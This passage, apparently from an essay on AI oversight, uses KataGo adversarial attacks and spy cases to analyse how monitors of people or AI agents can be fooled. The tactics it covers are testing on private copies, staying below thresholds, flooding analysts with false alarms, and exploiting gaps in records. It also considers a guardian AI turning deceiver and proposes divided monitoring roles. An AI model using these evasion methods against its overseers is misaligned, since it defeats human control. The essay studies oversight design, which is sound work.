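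The attackers in Go could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while it stayed the same, an advantage that a guardian's owner can partly deny to a deceiver. Suppose a detector misses one deceptive message in 1,000, and a deceiver can't tell beforehand which one. If he has a private copy to test on, 5,000 attempts give him a better than 99% chance of finding a message that gets through. Otherwise he has to test on the real detector, where his first attempt will almost certainly raise the alarm. But keeping the detector secret offers only limited protection, because the Go adversary also won a few games against programs it had never trained on. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring trick from game records and beat a top-ranked program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

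A deceiver also has more to do than fool the detector. The Go adversary could play any strange moves as long as it won, whereas a spy has to get documents out of the building and an AI agent has to make its malicious program work. Behaviour that gets past the detector may ruin the plan or alert a different guardian. But Go has fixed rules and KataGo could see the whole board, while a guardian watching people or AI agents faces far more possible tricks and sees much less of what is happening.

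### The guardian as a deceiver

A guardian that understood deceivers deeply would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would also have much of what it needs to deceive. To see through a cover story, it has to judge what an investigator would find convincing, and it could use the same judgement to invent one. Aitchison and colleagues used predictions of other players' beliefs in this way, to train simulated soldiers to mislead those players.

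Some human guardians have misused their understanding of deception. Ames and Hanssen learned on the job what investigators looked for, and their work gave them access to the names of people who might expose them. But most counterintelligence officers know similar things and stay loyal. Understanding deception does not cause disloyalty, but it makes a disloyal guardian more dangerous.

Access probably mattered at least as much as insight in these cases, since even a spy as careless as Ames did great damage. This favours limiting what a guardian can do, as Bengio and colleagues propose, over limiting what it can understand, as with the genie. A guardian that can only answer questions can't steal anything itself, but it can still mislead the people who read its answers, and if they trust it completely they will act on what it tells them.

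### Dividing the work

An organisation could split these abilities up rather than give them all to one guardian. A narrow detector would flag anomalies without needing to understand minds. A separate analyst would propose explanations, and people would decide what to do, so the analyst wouldn't need the power to act.

In the earlier example of 10,000 employees and 10 spies, the first test flagged 8 spies and about 100 loyal employees. Suppose an analyst then reviews everyone flagged, recognises 70% of the spies and wrongly suspects 5% of the loyal employees. That would leave five or six spies and about five loyal employees, a group small enough to investigate properly. But the organisation would now miss four or five of the ten spies instead of two, because a spy escapes if either the test or the analyst misses them.

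A deceiver who can't fool the detector could try to overwhelm the analyst. If he can raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the detector will flag about 500 loyal employees. An analyst with time for only 108 files would then read about one in five of the flagged files and recognise about one spy. The KGB did something similar when an officer's story about careless agents occupied CIA investigators for much of two years.

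A deceiver could also stay just below the detector's threshold, so that the analyst never sees his file. Sending the analyst a random sample of unflagged files would make this riskier for him. It would also reveal blind spots like KataGo's, unless the analyst shared them. An analyst built from the same language model as the detector, or as the AI it was watching, might well share them.

Another difficulty is that the Scientist AI would retain no memory between questions, whereas investigators needed years of records to identify Ames. Someone could keep the records and submit them all with each question, leaving out the system's earlier answers because feeding those back is one way to turn it into an agent. But whoever keeps the records would then decide what the system sees. Ames's polygraph examiners didn't have his background check, and a mole in charge of the records could create such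 gaps deliberately.

The people in charge also have to judge the analyst's conclusions. A bare probability gives the analyst little opportunity to manipulate them, but it is hard to check. A long explanation is easier to question but also easier to make misleading. They would be safer requiring the analyst to name a test that someone else can carry out, such as comparing certain deposits with certain meetings. The analyst could still steer people away from the right test, but would have more trouble getting them to accept a false accusation.

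The final decision can reveal the guardian's methods. A deceiver who loses his access an hour after sending a particular message can guess what the detector noticed, and will avoid it next time. The headquarters job the FBI offered Hanssen could avoid this problem only if he believed the offer was genuine, so somebody had to think about how he would interpret it.
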